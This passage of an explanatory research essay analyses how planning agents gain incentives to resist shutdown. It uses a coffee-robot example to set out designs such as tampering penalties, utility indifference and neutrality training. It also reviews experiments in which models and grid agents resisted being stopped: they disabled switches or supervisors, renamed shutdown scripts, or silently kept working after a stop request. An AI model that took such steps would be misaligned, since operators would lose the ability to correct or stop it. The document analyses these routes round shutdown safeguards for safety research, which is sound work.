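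Designers might try to avoid the calculation by making the penalty enormous. Suppose it is 10,000, and once in 200 trips the camera mistakes a robot walking past for one that is tampering. The expected penalty per trip is then $10{,}000/200 = 50$. With a horizon of 50, setting out has an expected cost of $14 + 50 = 64$, while standing still costs 50, so the robot never leaves unless it finds a route out of the camera's view.

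### Routes that the penalty misses

Suppose the robot can cover the camera in one step and then disable the switch in two. The total cost is 13, which is less than 14, and the size of the penalty no longer matters.

At this horizon, the robot's expected loss from shutdown is $0.1 \times (50 - 10) = 4$. Any way of preventing shutdown that costs less than 4 and avoids the penalty is therefore better than setting out. If method $i$ costs $d_i$ and the penalty catches it with probability $q_i$, the cheapest plan that prevents shutdown costs

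$$10 + \min_i\,(d_i + q_i P).$$

Raising $P$ raises the cost of every method with $q_i > 0$ and leaves the other costs unchanged. Once $P$ is large enough, the planner picks the lowest-cost method that the penalty doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. At a horizon of 1,000, the expected loss is 99, so a planner would accept a detour of up to 98 steps to avoid the penalty.

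*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) considers adding penalties for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and for building new agents without buttons. It finds this approach generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers has a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. It cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutating and selecting designs, had to produce an oscillator. One of its solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

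Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to run such a search at all, even if the programmers expect it to fail. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. This comparison is less helpful for a planner, whose search always considers bad plans along with good ones. But their advice still applies to the cost, because designers wouldn't need to find every method of preventing shutdown if the robot lost nothing by being shut down.

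A penalty may be enough for a weak planner. A tabletop arm has few ways to interfere with its off switch, and its designers could add a penalty for each new one they see. But they have to notice the interference and then stop the robot, and they may not be able to stop a robot that has disabled its switch.

### What the penalty measures

The camera illustrates a harder problem, which is deciding what counts as resisting correction. Designers could penalize particular actions, which for an arm like V-JEPA 2-AC's would mean penalizing hand positions near the switch. The robot would then incur the penalty when it reached past the switch for a cup, but not when it jammed the switch with a broom handle.

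Designers could instead assign a cost to a state of the world, such as the switch not working. The robot would then incur the cost however the switch broke, even if a cleaner broke it, so it would have a reason to get the switch repaired. Soares and colleagues count a tendency to repair safety measures, or at least report the damage, as part of corrigibility. But the robot would incur no cost for locking the operators out of the room or talking them out of pressing the switch, because the switch would still work.

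A cost on anything that lowers the predicted chance of shutdown would apply to a robot that locks doors against its operators or persuades them not to stop it, but it would also apply to harmless behaviour. A robot that goes around a crowded corridor lowers the chance from 0.1 to 0.02, and a robot that does its job well lowers it too. The cost should instead depend on whether the robot would stop if the operators decided to stop it. To measure that, the world model has to predict what would happen in a situation that may never arise. If the predictions are sometimes wrong, the search will favour plans whose cost they underestimate.

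People could also rate plans for tampering and train a network on their ratings. The network might detect methods that nobody had listed, but a thorough search tends to find the plans it rates wrongly, which is the weakness Byrnes found in learned kindness terms.

### Charging for disobedience after the button

Penalizing the robot only when it disobeys may seem simpler. Suppose the button sends a signal instead of cutting the power, and the robot has to stop itself. Without a penalty, the robot ignores the signal and delivers the coffee at a cost of 10. It has no reason to disable the button, because the signal can't force it to stop.

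Now suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1,000 for carrying on after the signal. If someone presses the button, it stops, and its total cost is 50. Setting out without disabling the button once again costs 14, while disabling it first costs 12. The penalty makes the robot obey the signal but also gives it a reason to prevent the signal. A larger penalty doesn't help, because a robot that stops never incurs it.

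Soares and colleagues analysed this problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for the case where nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, for the case where somebody does. They prove that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up other things it values to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to cause the press. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

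The coffee robot has a small safe range between these failures. As calculated earlier, if it can disable its switch in two steps or press it in one, it leaves the switch alone when the cost counted after a shutdown is between about 9 and 30. If tampering had no cost, the only safe value would be 10, the cost of delivering the coffee without interruption.

### Making shutdown cost nothing extra

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method that sets this value automatically. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it under the name utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction that makes its expected utility equal to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. For a planner, this means charging the off state whatever the robot would otherwise have paid. The coffee robot compares

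$$J_{\text{set out}} = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10 = 10, \qquad J_{\text{disable}} = 12.$$

The robot sets out, and the comparison is the same at a horizon of 1,000, so designers don't have to raise a penalty as planners look further ahead. They also don't have to list methods of tampering, because none of them saves anything. Once someone presses the button, the robot still obeys, because the correction is the same whatever it does next and so can't make disobedience more attractive.

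The correction has to change as the robot learns more. Suppose the designers fix the charge for shutdown at 10, and the robot then finds a coffee machine so close that finishing would cost only 4. Shutdown would now cost 6 more than finishing, so the robot would again have a reason to prevent shutdown.

Utility indifference leaves the robot with no reason to keep its switch working. If the normal route costs 10 and a shortcut costs 9 but knocks a wire off the switch, the robot takes the shortcut. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will give up its ability to shut down for any gain, however small. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Even if its utility function penalizes it for machines that keep running after a press, the agent won't spend any extra effort to make them obey a shutdown command, because the correction makes up for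 the penalty. The definition in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, also requires the AI to want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself.

A modest penalty could help if the correction works, because the robot then damages its switch only when doing so saves steps on the task. A penalty of 5 with a 0.4 chance of detection raises the expected cost of the shortcut to 11, so the robot takes the normal route at any horizon. The designers have to include this penalty in the ordinary cost, because the correction cancels anything added only after a press. The penalty doesn't cover kinds of damage the designers didn't list, but the correction removes the robot's reason to look for them just to stay on.

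The correction has another flaw, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. They imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so its expected utility is 5. The agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after a press too, so the agent builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

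The coffee robot could do the same. Suppose the corridor is blocked half the time, and delivery then takes 40 steps instead of 10. A trip costs 25 steps on average. If the robot spends 2 steps rigging its switch to trigger whenever the corridor is blocked, every uninterrupted trip costs 12 steps, and the correction assigns the same cost to interrupted trips. The robot would rig the switch and never deliver coffee when the corridor is blocked.

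### Planning as if the button did not exist

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the news. For the coffee robot, the correction would assign an interrupted trip the cost it would have had if the switch had done nothing, including the cost of any blocked corridor. Rigging the switch would then cost 27, and setting out would cost 25.

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning (2021) applies this idea to the world model. The agent builds a second model that differs from the real world in a chosen way, finds the best action in that model, and carries out the same action in reality. For an emergency stop, the planning model leaves out the button's effect. The coffee robot compares 10 with 12 and sets out, and the real button still stops it when someone presses it. This is easy to add to a planner because it needs no new cost term. A world model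 trained on the actions the motors actually carried out may already come close to this planning model.

A planner that leaves out the button can't plan sensibly for being stopped. Suppose a route of 8 steps passes a desk where the operators stop 90% of robots. The planner takes it, because 8 is less than the usual route's 10. Its expected cost is $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 50 = 45.8$, compared with 14 for the usual route. Utility indifference has the same drawback. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent acts as if it believes nobody will press the button. Removing the button from the planning model also gives the robot no reason to protect the button, so it would still take the shortcut that knocks off the wire.

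According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a method by Hudson (2025) transforms the training problem so that agents act as if they could reject shutdown requests at no cost, but accept the requests when people make them. On that description, the coffee robot would again compare 10 with 12, but would stop when asked. The method is one of the few proposals tested in experiments.

### Thornley's theorems and the aversion to tampering

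Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks more generally which properties of an agent lead it to interfere with its button. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proves three theorems, each under stated conditions:

1. An agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. This is the theorem that Thorstad criticizes for leaving out the request to stop.
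2. An agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or from 0 to 5 in a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, it can lack a preference about at most 6.
3. An agent that is patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up something now to prevent or cause a press later, and a more patient agent will give up more. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the next, when it can discover 101.

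The theorem about preferences between runs assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects. People sometimes can't, but a cost-minimizing planner always can, because it assigns every plan a numerical cost. A planner's patience corresponds to the length of its horizon. The coffee robot will accept an added cost of almost 4 to prevent shutdown at a horizon of 50, and almost 99 at a horizon of 1,000.

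The first theorem also assumes that the agent values two histories equally if they differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button. A planner with a penalty for tampering violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley acknowledges that adding such a penalty is a natural way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but he doubts that anyone could rely on it, for two reasons.

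Thornley doubts that training would give an agent a general aversion to interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose developers give the agent a lower reward whenever it blocks a person's path to the button, until it stops. They might have taught it to dislike interfering with the button, or only to dislike blocking the path. If it learned only the second, it could still hide behaviour that people wouldn't like, make threats, get another agent to block the button, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers could train against each of these, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general rule or just a longer list of things to avoid. Thornley also doubts that the aversion would always be strong enough, since one that works in training might not restrain the agent when it finds an unusually large opportunity.

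The doubt about strength matters less for a planner with a handwritten penalty, because engineers can read the penalty's value and, if the cost is bounded, calculate the most the planner could save by resisting correction. The doubt about generality is just as serious for a planner, because a formula for tampering can miss the same cases that training does.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He thinks this is a much stronger assumption than Thornley's starting point, that AI systems won't always do what we want, because an agent can fail to do what we want without being willing to cause a catastrophe.

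This reply is reasonable for agents that learn some concern for people along with everything else. For a planner with a fixed cost, however, it depends on the designers having already written the cost they are trying to write. Even if Thorstad is right that a coffee robot would never threaten humanity, the robot could still be hard to switch off.

### Ignoring how long the run lasts

Thornley himself proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. He would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. The agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs lasted equally long, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley argues that under some further conditions such an agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

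Suppose the coffee robot can lower its chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.01 by disabling the switch. In runs that end in an early shutdown, setting out and disabling the switch both cost 50. In uninterrupted runs, setting out costs 10 and disabling the switch costs 12. Setting out is no worse for any run length and better for one, so the robot sets out, even though disabling the switch makes an uninterrupted run more likely. A planner could apply this rule by scoring each candidate plan separately for every possible time of shutdown. The rule cannot rank the two plans if disabling the switch removes the risk entirely, because it compares only plans that leave the same run lengths possible.

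A penalty needs a definition of tampering, but this method needs only the length of the run, which is easy to measure. Thornley thinks this makes the method easier to train reliably. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested the idea with simple agents on small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks. Their agents collect coins of different values on a grid before a time limit, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays each grid 32 times. For each run, its reward depends on what share it collects of the coins available in a run of that length. The reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The best strategy is to vary the length at random and collect as much as possible each time.

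Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps and tested them on new grids. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks between two lengths with equal probability, and usefulness, which is the share of available coins the agent collects for the length it chose.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
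|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the other agents from memorizing the training grids.

They also trained four language models with the same kind of reward and tested them on choices in written scenarios. In one test, a model has a 65% chance of shutdown early and a 35% chance of shutdown late, and its work will score 3 or 9 accordingly. It can spend time on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, which raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for each shutdown time by 2. A neutral agent would refuse. On 7 October 2026 the team replaced its earlier language-model results after finding that the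 order of the options had partly driven them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* now reports that, compared with ordinary training, the reward reduced the share of answers that accepted lower scores at each shutdown time to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. The models still made that choice in 66% to 93% of answers, so they remained far from neutral. On a test where that choice gained less, one model's share was 45%, compared with 71% under ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues point out that more random choices alone could not have pushed the share below half.

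Thorstad objects that neutral agents can perform badly. A neutral agent reasons like someone who doesn't pay taxes because he will have more money that way whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, if a neutral agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it picks between them at random and collects about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long run. The usefulness score doesn't show this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

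Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in that sense, but the team hasn't tested this yet. The loss of usefulness depends largely on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, a neutral coffee robot won't spend two steps recharging to avoid one. If only the operators' switch counts, the loss is smaller, but training has to teach the agent the difference. In the online discussion of the paper, someone defending the approach concedes that it doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents, which could keep running after a shutdown. They argue that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide these agents, so people would probably notice them.

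### Wanting to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the opposite preference, a final goal of being shut down. People would shut it down when it had done something useful. Martin and colleagues had suggested something similar for their idealized agents. If the AI escaped human control, it would shut itself off instead of doing harm. Goldstein and Robinson compare this to a tripwire that reveals dangerous capabilities.

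To build such a coffee robot, designers could assign a cost of 1 to every step it is on and switch it off when the coffee arrives. Delivering the coffee would have a total cost of 10, and the robot would have no reason to disable its switch. But it would take any quicker way of being switched off, so the designers have to keep the switch out of its reach. If pouring water into the printer takes 3 steps and makes the operators shut the robot down at once, it will pour the water. Soares and colleagues raised this danger of manipulation, and Goldstein and Robinson consider it less serious than it looks. For the coffee robot, the seriousness depends on whether operators react faster to bad behaviour than to finished work, and people usually react quickly to damage such as a flooded printer.

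### Whether small changes undo good behaviour

Suppose one of these methods works in the laboratory. The robot's designers need to know whether its good behaviour will carry over to the slightly different building where it will work. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, proved a result about this for Markov decision processes. They mark some states as safe, such as the off state, and assume that an agent can't leave them.

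Suppose that in the original environment every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible there reaches a safe state in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the rewards and the results of actions are nearly the same.

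The assumption about every nearly optimal policy excludes agents for which behaving well costs only slightly less than misbehaving. Suppose the camera always catches the coffee robot and the penalty is 2.1. Setting out costs 14 and disabling the switch costs 14.1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the chance of shutdown rises from 0.1 to 0.103, setting out costs 14.12, and the robot disables the switch. A designer who wants good behaviour to survive small errors in the world model needs a penalty well above the threshold.

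The result also requires that no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one. To show what can happen otherwise, Gunter and colleagues replace the off state with a nearly identical one that the agent has a small chance of leaving at each step. The changed environment can be arbitrarily similar to the original, yet all its nearly optimal policies go to the imitation state, wait there and later return to work, and none ever shuts down. They call this playing dead and compare it to what digital organisms did in experiments on simulated evolution.

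They acknowledge that the theorem has limits. The changes in environment it allows may be far smaller than the difference between a laboratory and an office. An agent can meet the definition of safety and still resist shutdown for a while before it stops. Adding a small chance of shutdown at every step would make any environment safe by this definition, but it would not make anyone safer in practice. The theorem also shows only that good behaviour carries over from one environment to another, so the designers must already have an agent that shuts down.

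## What experiments on running systems show

Since 2017, researchers have tested how agents respond to having an off switch, first using learning algorithms on small grids and later using language models that work at a command line. The grid experiments are cruder, but their agents are closer to cost-minimizing planners because they optimize an explicit numerical objective.

### The interruption task

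Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, designed a small warehouse where an agent has to walk to a goal. The route passes through a corridor cell that, half the time, stops the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point at every step, including the steps it spends stopped. It can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but this lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12.

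Walking straight through scores 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. Pressing the button first always scores 38. A planner that adds up these points over the first H steps chooses the straight route only if H is between 8 and 11. At 12 steps, the button route has just enough time to reach the goal and scores 38, while the straight route averages 15. The coffee robot's safe range was wider, from 11 to 29 steps, because it was less likely to be shut down and earned no bonus for delivering.

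Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they judged agents only on episodes without one. By that measure, pressing the button that disables interruption loses 4 points. They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Neither algorithm simulates the future as a planner does. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

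When the corridor cell stopped an agent that had chosen to go left, the agent actually carried out the move "up", which kept it in place. Rainbow ignored the interruption, as intended, only because Leike and colleagues made a small change to the code so that it learned from "up" instead of "left". Engineers who train a world model must likewise decide whether to record commands or the movements that followed.

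Orseau and Armstrong had suspected that the type of algorithm explained such differences. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn about the best policy whatever they are doing at the time, while on-policy algorithms, such as ordinary Sarsa, learn about the policy they are following. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this rule fails, because one on-policy version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. Engineers therefore have to check what each algorithm learns from an interruption.

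*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a different remedy. When an operator interrupts the agent, the system switches it to a simulated world where it seems to keep working and earning reward. The interruption therefore doesn't reduce its reward, much as with utility indifference. This might work for a planner that scores camera images, but one whose cost function measured real coffee, and whose world model predicted the switch to a simulation, would still count the coffee as missing.

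### A learner that disables its supervisor

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained a policy directly on an exact model of a small world, which is a step closer to planning. People in this world sometimes ask for water. The learner can bring it, which earns 3 points of thanks, or work on its own task for a set reward per step. A supervisor ends the run whenever the learner is about to cause harm, including by letting a request lapse.

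Balogh then gave the learner an action that disables the supervisor. This takes one step, and afterwards nothing interrupts the learner's own task. Balogh calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 0.5 chance of a request at each step, disabling her is the better policy when the thanks are worth less than about 0.82 of the learner's own reward per step. If the thanks are worth 3, the learner's own reward has to be above about 3.7. In all five simulation runs with an own reward of 6, the learner frequently disabled the supervisor.

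But when the supervisor corrected the learner by carrying out the right action herself, without ending its run, the learner's probability of disabling her rounded to zero. Balogh attributes this to her doing the learner's work for it. For a similar reason, the reactor controller with a reliable backup had no incentive to resist.

The paper mainly proposes a veto on any action that a learned measure rates as harmful to the people asking for water. The veto holds however large the learner's own reward becomes, but, as Balogh acknowledges, it doesn't protect the supervisor. LeCun's guardrails could have the same gap, since a rule against harming people can work perfectly without covering the off switch. The evidence is narrow, however, because Balogh chose the rewards in a very small world, and the learner disabled an overseer, not a switch that would cut its own power.

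### Plans written by a language model

As of October 2026, no published test appears to give a planner with a learned world model an off switch it could disable. The nearest experiment uses language models to write the plans. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the warehouse grid to two models and asked each for a complete list of moves in a single reply. The description explained how the grid worked but did not mention safety. The task resembled a planner's because each model had to choose every move before taking the first one, with a stated reward and a step limit. However, the models did not score each candidate plan as a planner would, so nobody can inspect the alternatives they rejected.

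When Gallego asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to reach the target efficiently, it took the 12-step route through the button. It did the same when prompted to reason step by step and when allowed to revise its strategy after seeing its reward. Google's Gemini 3 Flash pressed the button in some runs but not others. Gallego ran each condition with only three random seeds.

In another condition, the model received an unexplained warning whenever it stepped on the button. After a few episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to avoid that cell and took the 8-step route from then on. It did the same even when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings. But the rule described the button's cell as a hazard and included nothing about leaving interruptions alone, so it would probably not stop the model from disabling the interruption in some other way. Thornley expects training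 against tampering to teach this kind of narrow lesson.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Language models start with information that grid agents have to discover, such as what a shutdown script is and how to edit a file. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested how models use this information. Thorstad calls their 2026 study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

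According to his account, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

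When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Clarifying that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Thorstad is right that the high rates without such instructions are unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to believe that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. But the coffee robot's cost function also covers only its task, and that is enough to make it disable its switch. Thorstad also has reservations about treating the study as evidence of catastrophic risk, because it involved no significant harm and only one kind of task, and because the resistance that persisted after instructions came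 largely from one model.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reran a version of the test. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the shutdown message. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| Condition | Ran the command at once |
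|---|---|
| Shutdown announced during the task | 7% |
| Also told in advance to comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Told this, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 93% failure rate in the first condition includes cases without sabotage, where the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script. When the model was instructed in advance to comply, some of the remaining failures were attempts to rename the script or remove the permission to run it. The model's written reasoning always justified not complying by the need to finish the task or avoid losing progress, and it often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

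With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 episodes each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original instructions had been ambiguous, because they told the model both to solve the problems and to let itself be stopped. They call this a risk of accidents and say it is not strong evidence that models pursue survival for its own sake. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clearer instructions were less effective, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test.

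A commenter on the post objected that clear instructions had only outweighed the reasoning that leads to resistance. He said the model could still work out that staying on helps with its task, and developers can't write an instruction against every other step that might help. Another participant argued that the model resisted because shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and that the test gave no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation acquired in training. The commenter replied that this narrower reasoning was what worried him, because it applies to so many tasks.

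A planner with a fixed task cost can have only the narrow motive. The results are evidence against anything like the extra term $b$, which makes being off bad in itself, because with such a term, being wiped and replaced should have changed the model's behaviour. They are not evidence against Russell's argument. The last row of the table also supports LeCun's claim that self-preservation ends with the task, since the models had no work left to protect.

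### Requests to stop in the middle of other work

Results from a single set of maths problems may not apply to other work, and models may recognize a well-known test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by turning existing recordings of agents at work into tests. The method cuts off a recording at some point, inserts a request to stop, and asks a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a controller to check whether the request carries the operator's signature. Co-author Elliott Thornley also worked on the neutrality training of Cullen and colleagues.

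The team tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: a set of software bugs, the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and conversations between real developers and coding agents. They tried six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. When the signature check was available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the software bugs, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developers' conversations.

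The team also ran a smaller number of tests in which the agent could not check the request. In another set, it hid a request to stop in files and query results that the agent read during its work. The right response there was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
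| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the failure to stop therefore seems to come from doubt about who sent the request. Ignoring unsigned text makes a model harder to hijack but also harder to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason for continuing, in 39% of failures, was that the request looked suspicious. Without the check, the model silently kept working in 77% of the failures across both benchmarks.

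Doubt doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' conversations came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. After receiving a message that the token budget was almost used up and that it should stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that the models' stated reasons don't establish what caused the behaviour.

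We can roughly compare the timing of the failures with the coffee robot's incentive to ignore a request to stop. If the robot has a receding horizon of 50 steps, ignoring the request lowers its cost by 40 when delivery is 10 steps away and by 49 when it is 1 step away, so the incentive grows as the robot nears delivery. On the software bugs, failures rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late. On Terminal-Bench 2 they peaked near the middle and then fell, and on the developers' conversations they hardly changed. Position in a recording is a poor measure of how much work remains, but the data show little sign that the models weigh costs as a planner would.

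ShutdownMod tests only whether an agent complies with a shutdown request that has already arrived. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. This kind of test would also miss the coffee robot's detour, which happens before anyone asks the robot to stop. The models had no switch to tamper with, and in the two benchmarks the team never executed the commands the models proposed. Palisade's maths test comes closer to testing for shutdown avoidance, because the models could reach the script that would shut them down.

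### How much of this applies to a planner

Staying on is only one subgoal that could help with a task. A language model with a short, bounded task might also look for a password that nobody gave it, if the password would help it finish.

There are good reasons not to apply results about language models to cost-minimizing planners. A language-model agent has no explicit cost function or horizon when it runs, so nobody can calculate when resistance becomes worthwhile, the way we can calculate the 30-step threshold for the coffee robot. Its instructions can also conflict, and much of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's evidence suggests that they did in the maths test. In a planner, the cost function settles every conflict, so a clearer request would help only if it changed what the planner predicts.

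A language model may also have learned its behaviour from text. Its training data include stories about machines that refuse to be switched off and many accounts of people getting around obstacles to finish a job. Neither would affect a planner trained on video of a robot arm. LeCun could reasonably say that these experiments show that the systems he wants to replace are unreliable.

On the other hand, the tasks were short and had clear ends, and models still found steps that kept them running. This is evidence that bounded tasks are not enough to prevent instrumental subgoals. Learning from text also can't explain the grid results. A2C, Balogh's learner and the camera-blocking agent in the MONA experiments had not been trained on text about robots. They interfered with an interruption or an overseer because doing so raised their reward. When the agent lost nothing by being interrupted, as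 when Balogh's supervisor took over the work or when shutdown came after the maths answers had been submitted, the interference disappeared or nearly disappeared. Calculations like the one for the coffee robot predict this pattern.

The grid experiments are therefore the better guide to a planner's incentives, though none of their agents had to learn a world model and search over it. The low failure rates in ShutdownMod are little reassurance about planners, because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a planner with only a task cost has no such training. The language-model results are more useful as evidence of what a system can do with knowledge of shutdown mechanisms. Current robot planners' world models contain almost no information about switches, whereas language models already contain information about what a script does and how to disable it. The maths test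 shows that a system with this information can use it against a shutdown without being told to, but not how often a planner's search would find such a step.

Researchers could test this on the 2017 grid by training a small world model on recordings of agents that the corridor cell sometimes stops, then letting a planner search with different horizons. If the recordings contain the agents' commands, and the model predicts both outcomes at that cell with the right probabilities, the planner's first plan should use the straight route for horizons of 8 to 11 steps and the button for horizons of 12 steps or more. If the recordings contain the moves that the agents carried out, the planner should not use the button at any horizon.
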